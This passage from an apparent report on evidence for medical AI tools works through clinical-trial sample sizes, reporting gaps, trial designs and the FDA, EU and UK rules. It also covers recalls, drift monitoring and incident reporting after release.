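Suppose a tool reduces treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, or 5 fewer per 1,000 patients, which was also the estimate in Kenya. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (5% two-sided significance). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, the number of patients needed in each arm is:

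*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The result is about 10,800 patients per arm.

This assumes that the trial assigns patients individually. If it assigns clinicians, it needs more patients, because those who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less information. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. If each clinician sees *m* patients, the number needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

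Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 91 patients per clinician, the average in the Kenyan trial, and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.9. The trial now needs about 20,500 patients per arm, more than four times as many as the Kenyan trial had. The table shows how the need changes under other assumptions:

| Patients per clinician | Correlation | Design effect | Patients per arm | Clinicians per arm |
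|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 20,500 | 225 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 43,100 | 144 |
| 91 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 59,400 | 650 |

Each additional patient per clinician adds less information than the last. At a correlation of 0.01, one clinician's patients can never provide more information than 100 unrelated patients would, so the trial needs at least 108 clinicians per arm however long it runs.

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a much larger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%, and a design effect of 1.5. Detecting that fall takes only about 2,300 patients per arm before allowing for clustering. Halving the effect a trial aims to detect more than quadruples the number of patients it needs.

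The same arithmetic helps explain why Wilson and colleagues accepted some risk of leakage. If a fifth of the benefit leaked, the failure rate in the comparison group would fall to 1.9%. A trial that assigned patients individually would then need about 16,400 patients per arm, still fewer than the 20,500 needed by a trial that assigned clinicians and had no leakage. The extra patients would restore the chance of detecting an effect, but the trial would still underestimate the size of that effect.

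### Why "no safety signal" is weak evidence

Serious harms can be much rarer than treatment failures, so none may occur even in a large trial. If a harm affects a share *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if none of *n* patients is harmed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in *n* (the "rule of three").

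In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, it could still seriously harm up to about one patient in 1,600, or about 250 people across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. Most trials provide much less reassurance. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 trials and found a median of 100 participants. If 50 participants used the AI and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 6%.

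The rule also depends on somebody recognising the harm. If a tool makes doctors slightly more likely to miss pneumonia, each missed case looks like an ordinary mistake, and only a comparison of the two groups can reveal the increase. In the Kenyan trial, that comparison is too imprecise to help, because the odds of death or a hospital stay could be from 70% lower to 94% higher with AI. Agweyu and colleagues mention simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes.

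### Unusual clinics and weak comparisons

Most trials take place at one site, as did 290 of the 348 for which Maru and colleagues had this information. Results can differ even between neighbouring hospitals. In the kidney trial, the alert's effect varied between the four hospitals by more than chance would easily explain, even though they belonged to the same health system.

Trial sites also tend to have good equipment and staff who know the software. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists on stored images. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting led it to reject photographs, and slow internet connections interrupted the nurses' work. A trial at a well-equipped eye hospital would probably not have revealed either problem.

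A trial's result also depends on the skill of its comparison group. Suppose software brings any doctor's adenoma detection rate up to 35% but no higher. A trial with doctors who start at 25% will show a 40% relative improvement, while one with doctors who start at 35% will show none. Both groups would meet a professional minimum, because the European standard for screening is 25% and one American standard is 35%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials and estimates improvements of 15% to 26% for three systems. Hospitals whose doctors already find many adenomas should expect smaller gains.

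Researchers can also unintentionally put the comparison group at a disadvantage, by barring doctors from using reference books, as in Microsoft's first study of MAI-DxO, or by coaching only the clinicians who have the tool, as in the 2025 Kenyan study. Conversely, unusually good care in the comparison group can make a tool look less useful. In the kidney trial, doctors without the alert stopped anti-inflammatory painkillers for 79% of the patients taking them, so the alert could add little.

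### Developer funding and missing results

Companies pay for many trials of their own products. A company can get a flattering result without falsifying anything by choosing an outcome that the software is likely to improve and a hospital where care is weak. But company funding is a poor reason to dismiss a trial, since few others may be willing to pay for one. It matters more whether people independent of the company chose the comparison, analysed the data and judged the outcomes. This is a good reason to give the 2026 Kenyan trial more weight than the 2025 study, in which OpenAI played a large part.

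Companies don't seem to publish much less than others. Maru and colleagues found journal articles within three years for 14% of studies sponsored by companies, 12% of those sponsored by hospitals and 15% of those sponsored by universities. These shares are all low, and even among 74 randomised trials that had finished before 2021, only 27 (36%) had results in a journal or on the registry within three years. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers matched articles to trials by registration number and would have missed articles that left it out. The problem is also older than medical AI. A Spanish study from 2003 found that 31% of trials at one hospital had been published in a journal within three years, the same share as for the AI trials.

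Nobody knows how many of the missing results were unfavourable. Suppose only half of all trials succeed, and that out of every 100, researchers publish 30 of the 50 successes and 7 of the other 50. Readers would then see 37 trials, 81% of them successful, the same share that Han and colleagues found among published trials. But that share would also appear if 81% of all trials succeeded and researchers published a random 37% of them. Lunde calls for researchers to register every evaluation of a tool used on patients, with a public protocol and analysis plan. Registration wouldn't force anyone to publish, but it would let reviewers count the missing results and notice when researchers had changed the main outcome.

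### What trial reports leave out

CONSORT-AI is a checklist for reports of AI trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced it in 2020, adding 14 items to the 37 in the general checklist for trials. The new items include the version of the software, how researchers handled poor-quality inputs and what errors the software made.

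In an early audit of 65 trials, the median report covered 90% of all the items. Like the averages for accuracy studies, this figure hides important gaps, since only 20% of the trials stated the software version and only 31% gave access to the full protocol. Two newer audits looked only at the 14 AI items. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) examined 19 trials, which covered 65% of these items overall. Ko and colleagues examined 74 reports on generative AI, almost all of it language models.

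| Item | Primary care trials | Generative AI trials |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 63% | 23% |
| Handling of poor-quality or missing inputs | 11% | 0% |
| Analysis of the software's errors | 11% | 36% |
| Whether others can get the software or code | 16% | 42% |

The columns aren't fully comparable. Ko and colleagues gave credit only if a report answered every part of an item, including whether the version had changed during the trial. Some items are also hard to apply to language models. Researchers can reject a blurred scan by a fixed rule, but they can't as easily define in advance when a patient's typed question is too poor to use.

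If a report doesn't state which version of a model was tested, readers can't tell whether the result applies to the product on sale. A name such as "GPT-4" isn't enough, because it covers several models that perform differently. The hidden instructions and settings matter too. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases many times at different levels of randomness. It was right every time at the lowest setting and 89% of the time at the highest, while the average number of different diagnoses it gave rose from 4.5 to 26. Only 20 of the 74 reports gave the hidden instructions. Agweyu and colleagues did much better, stating which release of GPT-4o they used and its settings, and sharing their materials publicly.

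### Should AI tools need outcome trials?

Supporters of mandatory trials argue that only trials show whether patients benefit. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* calls well-designed trials in ordinary practice "the only acceptable justification" for using AI systems that influence treatment. The kidney trial supports this view, since the alert changed prescriptions without clearly helping patients. Trials are also hard to run once everyone uses a tool. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* reports that fertility clinics began using AI to choose embryos without any randomised trial comparing it with embryologists' choices. Cost and delay are weak excuses for not running one, because clinics learn within a year whether an embryo has led to a birth.

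Opponents reply that trials are too slow and expensive for software. In its summary of *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert meeting, Stanford Medicine (2025) writes that by the time results appear, "the code may have changed a dozen times". According to Medical Dialogues' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Healthcare Explained*, the report also argues that a tool with several uses might need several trials. Fosset and colleagues object that a trial's average result may not apply to a hospital with different patients and routines.

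The objection that trials take too long is only partly right. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks, but their paper appeared almost 11 months later. Faster publication would have removed most of the delay. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, took nearly five years from first enrolment to final results, mainly because cancers between screenings take time to appear, which a different design wouldn't change.

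Ko and colleagues note that conventional AI models usually stay fixed, whereas companies often update language models without announcing it. The objection that trial results become outdated as tools change is therefore much stronger for chatbots than for image readers.

Whether an old trial's result applies to a newer model depends on why the original tool succeeded or failed, because the newer model may give better advice without making clinicians more likely to follow it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* recommends that researchers state in advance how a tool is supposed to improve patient outcomes, and measure that intermediate step as well as the outcomes themselves. Trials designed this way would be much more useful for judging later models.

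Requiring trials of all software would be excessive. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* suggests that tools meant only to improve clinicians' productivity may not always need a trial. If earlier trials have shown that a change in care saves lives, such as reopening a blocked heart artery sooner, it may be enough to show that the tool brings about that change. The case for an outcome trial is strongest when a tool affects diagnosis or treatment, its mistakes could do serious harm and nobody has shown that the change in care helps patients.

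### Cheaper and more flexible designs

A stepped-wedge trial starts with no clinic using the tool, then introduces it at one clinic after another in random order until all have it. This suits a health service that plans to install the tool everywhere anyway. Wilson and colleagues describe one by Selby and colleagues, which tested kidney alerts together with care instructions and staff training. Patients left hospital sooner, but overall deaths didn't change. The main weakness of the design is that the tool is always in wider use later in the trial, when care may have improved for other reasons. Researchers can adjust for a general trend, but they can less easily separate the tool's effect from that of another change made at the same time.

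Registry trials assign the tool at random but use existing records to find patients and count outcomes, which makes very large trials affordable. The British trial of AI stethoscopes followed more than 1.5 million people this way. But the results can mislead if the tool changes what clinicians write down. For example, software that prompts doctors to record more diagnoses could seem to make patients sicker. Deaths are a more reliable outcome because they don't depend on how thoroughly doctors write notes.

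The kidney trial used an even simpler method, in which the hospital's software randomly selected which eligible patients would trigger an alert. Technology companies test website changes in much the same way. Hospitals could do this routinely for alerts whose effects appear in patient records within days or weeks. It works less well for tools that teach clinicians something lasting, because clinicians will apply what they learn to every patient, including those in the control group.

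Platform trials deal most directly with ageing software. Fosset and colleagues propose adding each new version as another arm and retiring old ones, with rules set in advance for pausing a version that seems to harm a particular group. The difficulty is again the number of patients. If three versions share the 20,500 patients in the AI arm, none has enough to be judged separately. Pooling them shows whether the product and its updates help overall, which may be what a hospital most wants to know, but good results from one version could mask poor results from another. Researchers also have to adjust for repeated checks of the results, since each check makes it more likely that random variation will be mistaken for benefit or harm.

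An emulated trial uses existing records instead of assigning patients to groups. Researchers specify the trial they would have liked to run, find patients in the records who would have qualified, and compare those treated with and without the tool after adjusting for other differences. This is quick and can cover groups that trials leave out. But clinicians who choose to use a new tool may be more careful than their colleagues, and records rarely show this difference. *AI as an intervention* recommends using existing records to choose which model to take into a trial, which is safer because the trial can still reveal a mistake. Emulation also becomes much harder once every hospital has the tool, because the records no longer include similar patients treated without it during the same period.

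## What regulators ask for and what is monitored after release

Most companies can sell an AI tool without running any trial. In the US, 1,553 of the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices (96%) came through 510(k) clearance (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). This route lets a company sell a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

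### How 510(k) clearance works

The company chooses a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that its product has the same intended use. It then compares the two devices' technology. If they work differently, the company must show that the differences don't raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA reviews the file and decides whether the two are substantially equivalent.

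Suppose a company that makes software for flagging possible bleeding on brain scans names a rival's product as the predicate. It could run its software on several hundred stored scans and show that sensitivity and specificity are about as good as the rival's. This comparison doesn't change any patient's care, so if patients have never been shown to do better with the rival's product, the new one's benefit to patients is also unproven.

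Requiring a new device only to measure as well as existing ones is sensible for thermometers, because doctors already know what to do about a fever. The case for this standard is much weaker for an AI tool if nobody has shown that acting on its output helps.

Each cleared device can also become a predicate for the next. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices that contained no AI. Small losses in performance could add up along a chain of predicates. If each new product were two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth would be ten points below the original. The FDA can prevent this by setting minimum performance requirements for a type of device.

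The FDA usually sets these requirements through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate (a similar device already legally on the market). Only 40 of the authorisations that Alshahrani counted were De Novo grants, but 22 of them opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices. Requiring better evidence at this stage would therefore affect many later products. The strictest route, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. It accounted for 21 authorisations.

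### What the public record contains

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device. For 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023, these summaries often left out basic facts:

| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 323 (47%) |
| Sample size | 368 (53%) |
| Sensitivity | 525 (76%) |
| Positive predictive value | 648 (94%) |
| Patients' demographic details | 660 (96%) |

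Six of the summaries reported data from a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. Some of the gaps are harmless, since software that sharpens an image has no sensitivity to report. FDA reviewers also see much more than the summary, so a missing detail doesn't prove that the company never did the study. But a hospital can't see the full file, so if a summary doesn't describe the patients, the hospital can't tell whether they were like its own.

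Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials as well as summaries for 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of these 34 devices, 12 had results posted on the registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had been evaluated on patient outcomes. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, although its table classes four as retrospective. Most of the trials measured accuracy or another substitute for patients' health, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer.

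The true number of trials is almost certainly higher. Abulibdeh's team took the trial registration numbers from links in the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, some of which it couldn't read in full. A summary describes the evidence a company had when it applied, so it is unlikely to mention a trial that began after clearance. The team also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names alongside words such as "mortality", but this could miss papers that don't use the product's registered name.

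The census contains no trial known to have taken place in a single country outside the US, so it almost certainly omits MASAI. That Swedish breast-screening trial tested Transpara, which the FDA has cleared, on more than 100,000 women.

The denominator also includes scanners that use AI to produce a clearer picture, and few people would expect an outcome trial for those. Alshahrani found that imaging equipment such as ultrasound, CT and MRI machines made up a quarter of the FDA's list. The census didn't compare AI devices with devices that don't use AI, so it can't show that AI devices have weaker evidence.

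Even if the search missed nine out of every ten outcome evaluations, there would be only about 30, covering roughly 2% of the devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a staged system in which a device would need a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. The minimum of 2,000 is too low for many tools. The Kenyan trial showed that detecting even a halving of a 2% failure rate takes more than 4,000 patients.

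### Recalls and missing studies

In a recall, a company corrects or withdraws a product because of a fault. A recall may involve only a software update or a warning letter, so a recalled device often stays in use.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were involved in 109 of the recalls. Within a year of clearance, 79 of the recalls (43%) had occurred, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (uncertainty range 1.6 to 4.7).

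Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled:

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about clinical studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
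| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The last two rows suggest that hardware faults could explain why clinical studies look so protective in the first three. Hardware can break in ways that software can't. Recalls of AI devices have included a cracked probe handle and a lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, and a study of diagnostic accuracy would probably not have prevented either. If makers of scanners are less likely to report a clinical study than makers of diagnostic software, devices without a study will have more recalls even if the study makes no difference.

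After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and many other characteristics, the recall rate for devices with missing information was only 1.39 times the rate for devices with a reported study. The uncertainty range, 0.84 to 3.52, is consistent with no difference. Their abstract nevertheless reports an increased likelihood of recall, because they had decided to treat an 80% probability of a higher rate as evidence of increased risk, a looser standard than most medical research uses.

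The adjusted figure could also be too low, because the researchers adjusted for problems reported after release, such as wrong outputs. If poor testing causes wrong outputs that lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, and they suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also sell more units, so more people can notice a fault, and they may have better systems for reporting one. A faulty device can go for years without a recall if hardly anyone uses it or its maker never checks it.

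The two studies drew on largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Together they show that recalls are more common among devices without a reported study, but not that requiring a study would prevent recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. This seems worth trying, less because of the recall figures than because it would produce the missing evidence.

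### Software outside the device rules

Some clinical decision support needs no clearance because American law doesn't count it as a device. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal such as an ECG, or a pattern of such measurements.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision, rather than advising a patient directly.
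- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The Toronto kidney reader would fail the first condition, and UpDoc, which gives insulin instructions to patients, would fail the third. The fourth is the hardest to apply. A doctor can check a drug-interaction warning against a reference book. A language model also gives reasons, but these may not be what produced its answer, and a clinician with patients waiting may not have time to check them. A tool like AI Consult could formally meet the condition even while its users rely on it heavily.

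The FDA relaxed its guidance on such software in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a range of options. It now says it won't enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This spares developers from adding bad options to a list, but it also makes it easier for a clinician to accept an answer without considering an alternative.

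Exempt software can matter as much as cleared devices. The first Epic sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. The law that created the exemption requires the FDA to report on the risks and benefits of non-device software, and the American Hospital Association, a trade group, has sent comments for the next report. But makers of exempt software don't have to submit performance data or report injuries to the FDA as device makers do, so there will be little evidence for such a report.

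### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not even draft guidance, and the agency left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years. In 2019 the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general, and the main guidance followed years later.

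The paper would judge risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the four levels of independence, which insulin treatment can illustrate:

| Level | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explains how insulin works |
| Directs action | Tells the patient to take eight units |
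| Takes action under a professional's supervision | Changes an insulin pump's settings once a nurse approves |
| Fully autonomous | Changes the settings by itself |

A wrong answer at any of the last three levels could kill someone, so all three would score high for consequences. They differ in whether anyone has a chance to catch the mistake. The evidence on automation bias suggests that the last two may differ less than they appear to, because a nurse who approves every suggestion provides little protection.

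The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to testing before release. According to Lenz, the approach draws on medical training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. A developer would first test the software on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or cases, and then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The options include running the software on past patients' data, running it silently in a clinic, having actors play patients, having clinicians judge its answers, and doing a prospective study.

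The second stage matters more than the first. In the Oxford study, language models did much better alone than when members of the public used them, and a benchmark would have shown only how the models did alone. Of the five options for the second stage, only a prospective study with a suitable comparison group can show how clinicians respond to the advice and what happens to their patients. If developers can choose any of the five, most will presumably choose a cheaper one.

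The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two scales but says companies and reviewers need clear criteria for placing a product on them. It agrees with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, but wants worked examples of changes that do. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk.

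The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" and would prefer that developers test defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This is a good objection, because a language model's exam score supports a much narrower conclusion than a doctor's. A doctor who passes a licensing exam has also spent years on wards, so people can reasonably infer other skills from the result, whereas a model with the same mark may fail at something no doctor would get wrong.

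Lenz's more basic complaint is that device makers normally set pass marks by working back from what the product is meant to do, but the paper does not discuss how to do this for software whose answers vary.

There is also dispute over who should be responsible for these tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Developers are best equipped to evaluate the model itself, but they can't easily see when a hospital's nurses have stopped reading the alerts or its laboratory has changed a blood test. Making developers fully responsible would work only if hospitals gave them that information.

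One idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA guidance already allows this for some other devices, but Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do it in practice. Accepting more uncertainty would bring useful tools to patients sooner, but it would protect them only if monitoring found faults quickly, which is difficult.

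### The EU and the UK

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class, so an independent organisation, known as a notified body, must assess it before it can be sold. The developer must provide a clinical evaluation, but this can often rely on accuracy studies and published literature. Prof. Valmed, which made doctors faster but no more accurate in the ALLIANCE trial, went through this process.

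The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes most medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. Developers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the software so that people can oversee it, but these duties do not require them to show that patients benefit.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, it proposed regulating medical AI mainly through device law, which would remove most of the Act's direct duties. The law may have changed since, so developers would need to check it before relying on these dates.

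The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, where device rules still derive from older EU law. Those rules place some decision-support software in the lowest risk class, which lets its maker declare that it complies without an outside assessment. Britain has moved faster on monitoring after release. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to follow stricter rules on collecting safety data, and they must report serious incidents to the regulator, the MHRA, within 15 days. The MHRA set up a national commission in 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

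### Updating a tool under a pre-approved plan

Medical device rules developed around products that stay the same once sold. A significant change normally needs a new 510(k) submission, which would discourage a company from fixing an AI tool's weaknesses. To address this, the FDA lets the company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application.

In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as every update passes the agreed tests. For example, a plan for the Toronto kidney reader might allow retraining for a new make of ultrasound machine if sensitivity stayed above 90% on 300 new kidneys. The plan wouldn't allow the company to start offering the tool for adults.

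Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them. Alshahrani reports that the FDA finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

A plan's value depends on how it tests each update. If a company tries ten updates on the same 300 kidneys and releases the one that scores best, that update will look better than it is, because its score is partly luck. Testing each update on new cases avoids this but costs more. A plan can also allow an update that maintains average accuracy but makes the tool less accurate for a small group, unless it sets a minimum for that group too.

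Language models create a different problem, because many products rely on a model that another company controls. If the supplier changes the model, the product may behave differently, or worse, even if its maker changes nothing. According to Covington, the FDA holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and has asked how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect a supplier's updates. The FDA also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device makers could refer to in their applications. This would save repeated paperwork, but a file would be of little help if the supplier had since replaced the model it describes.

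### What drift monitoring compares

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a tool's inputs or performance after release, one form of the dataset shift that also separates hospitals from each other. In a letter to the FDA, the AHA (2025) named it among the problems that device rules don't yet fully account for. Monitoring software looks for drift by comparing recent data with a reference period, usually the months in which the tool was last shown to work:

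| What is compared | When the result arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages, scanner models and blood results | At once | A familiar sign that no longer means the same thing |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | At once | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| The tool's answers and the confirmed diagnoses | After weeks or years | Illness that nobody has diagnosed yet |

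Suppose a tool flagged 10% of patients in the reference period and the hospital sees 1,000 patients a week. In most weeks, the number of flags would fall between about 81 and 119 by chance alone. If it jumps to 150, something has changed, but staff can't tell from the count whether the software is faulty or the patients are sicker. In April 2020, this kind of monitoring at Michigan would have detected the surge in sepsis alerts immediately, but staff would still have had to work out that COVID-19 was the cause.

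A monitor can also raise too many false alarms. If it tests 40 measurements every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will raise two false alarms a week on average. Staff may then start ignoring the monitor just as they ignore the tool. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drift.

Drift monitoring also can't detect a fault that was present from the start, because the reference period contains it too. The coding errors in TPP's version of QRISK2 had affected some patients' scores for up to seven years. If the errors were present when practices first used the calculator, its scores would have looked stable.

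### Why the truth arrives late

Comparing the tool's answers with confirmed diagnoses is the best check, but the cases it misses take longer to confirm. Patients whom the tool flags have further tests within weeks, while those it misses go home and may not be diagnosed for a year or two.

Suppose a tool finds 80 of the 100 cancers in a screening programme. After three months, doctors have confirmed those 80 but discovered only 4 of the 20 it missed, so the tool appears to have found 80 of 84, a sensitivity of 95%. If a faulty update lowers the true sensitivity to 70%, and doctors again discover a fifth of the missed cancers within three months, the tool appears to have found 70 of 76, or 92%. The hospital would see a fall of three points instead of ten, which it could easily put down to chance. By the time the other missed cancers appear, the company may have released another version.

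Even when the diagnosis comes quickly, small hospitals may have too few cases. A hospital needs about 190 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study would each have needed about 20 months to see that many patients.

Treatment hides errors too, because a patient wrongly flagged for sepsis may get antibiotics, recover and look like a success.

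One measure in the FDA's discussion paper is for clinicians to regularly review a sample of cases. This works well for false alarms, because a reviewer can examine the flagged patients. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the earlier screening example, the tool did not flag 8,920 people, of whom only 10 were ill. A reviewer who checked 200 of the unflagged people at random would have an 80% chance of finding no missed cases. Checking people whose scores were just below the threshold would probably find more, but it would overlook ill people whose scores were far below it.

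### Incident reports and hospital checks

The FDA also relies on reports of malfunctions and injuries, which it collects in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, but reporting is voluntary for doctors. For the 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, the database held 489 reports: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These reports concerned only 36 of the devices. At least some of the other 655 have probably contributed to mistakes that do not appear in the database.

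The most likely reason for the low count is that people report faults they can see. A frozen screen is obviously a malfunction, but if software overlooks a tumour and the radiologist agrees, the case looks like an ordinary missed cancer, and nobody may think of the software when the tumour is found a year later. Clinicians may not even know that AI was involved, particularly when it is built into a scanner. The standard reporting codes also put AI errors in the same category as every other software problem.

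Ren and colleagues provide a rough test of how much the reports miss. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries. They found nothing relevant in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, even though each had a fault serious enough for a recall. The search may have missed a few reports that used a different product name. Of the 77 devices that appeared in at least one source, only 16 appeared in both, partly because not every American device is on sale in Europe.

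Adverse event reports can't be used to calculate an injury rate, because nobody knows how many patients each tool was used on. A report also doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. The reports are mainly useful for revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

Finding the rest falls largely to hospitals, and many don't do it. In the national survey by Nong's team, only about three in five American hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data. A check before installation also doesn't show whether a model stays accurate over the following year. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

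A sensible arrangement would have developers combine results from many hospitals, since that is the quickest way to collect enough missed cases to detect a decline in a tool's performance. Hospitals would supply confirmed diagnoses and report changes to their equipment and routines. This may be the only workable arrangement for hospitals with few cases.
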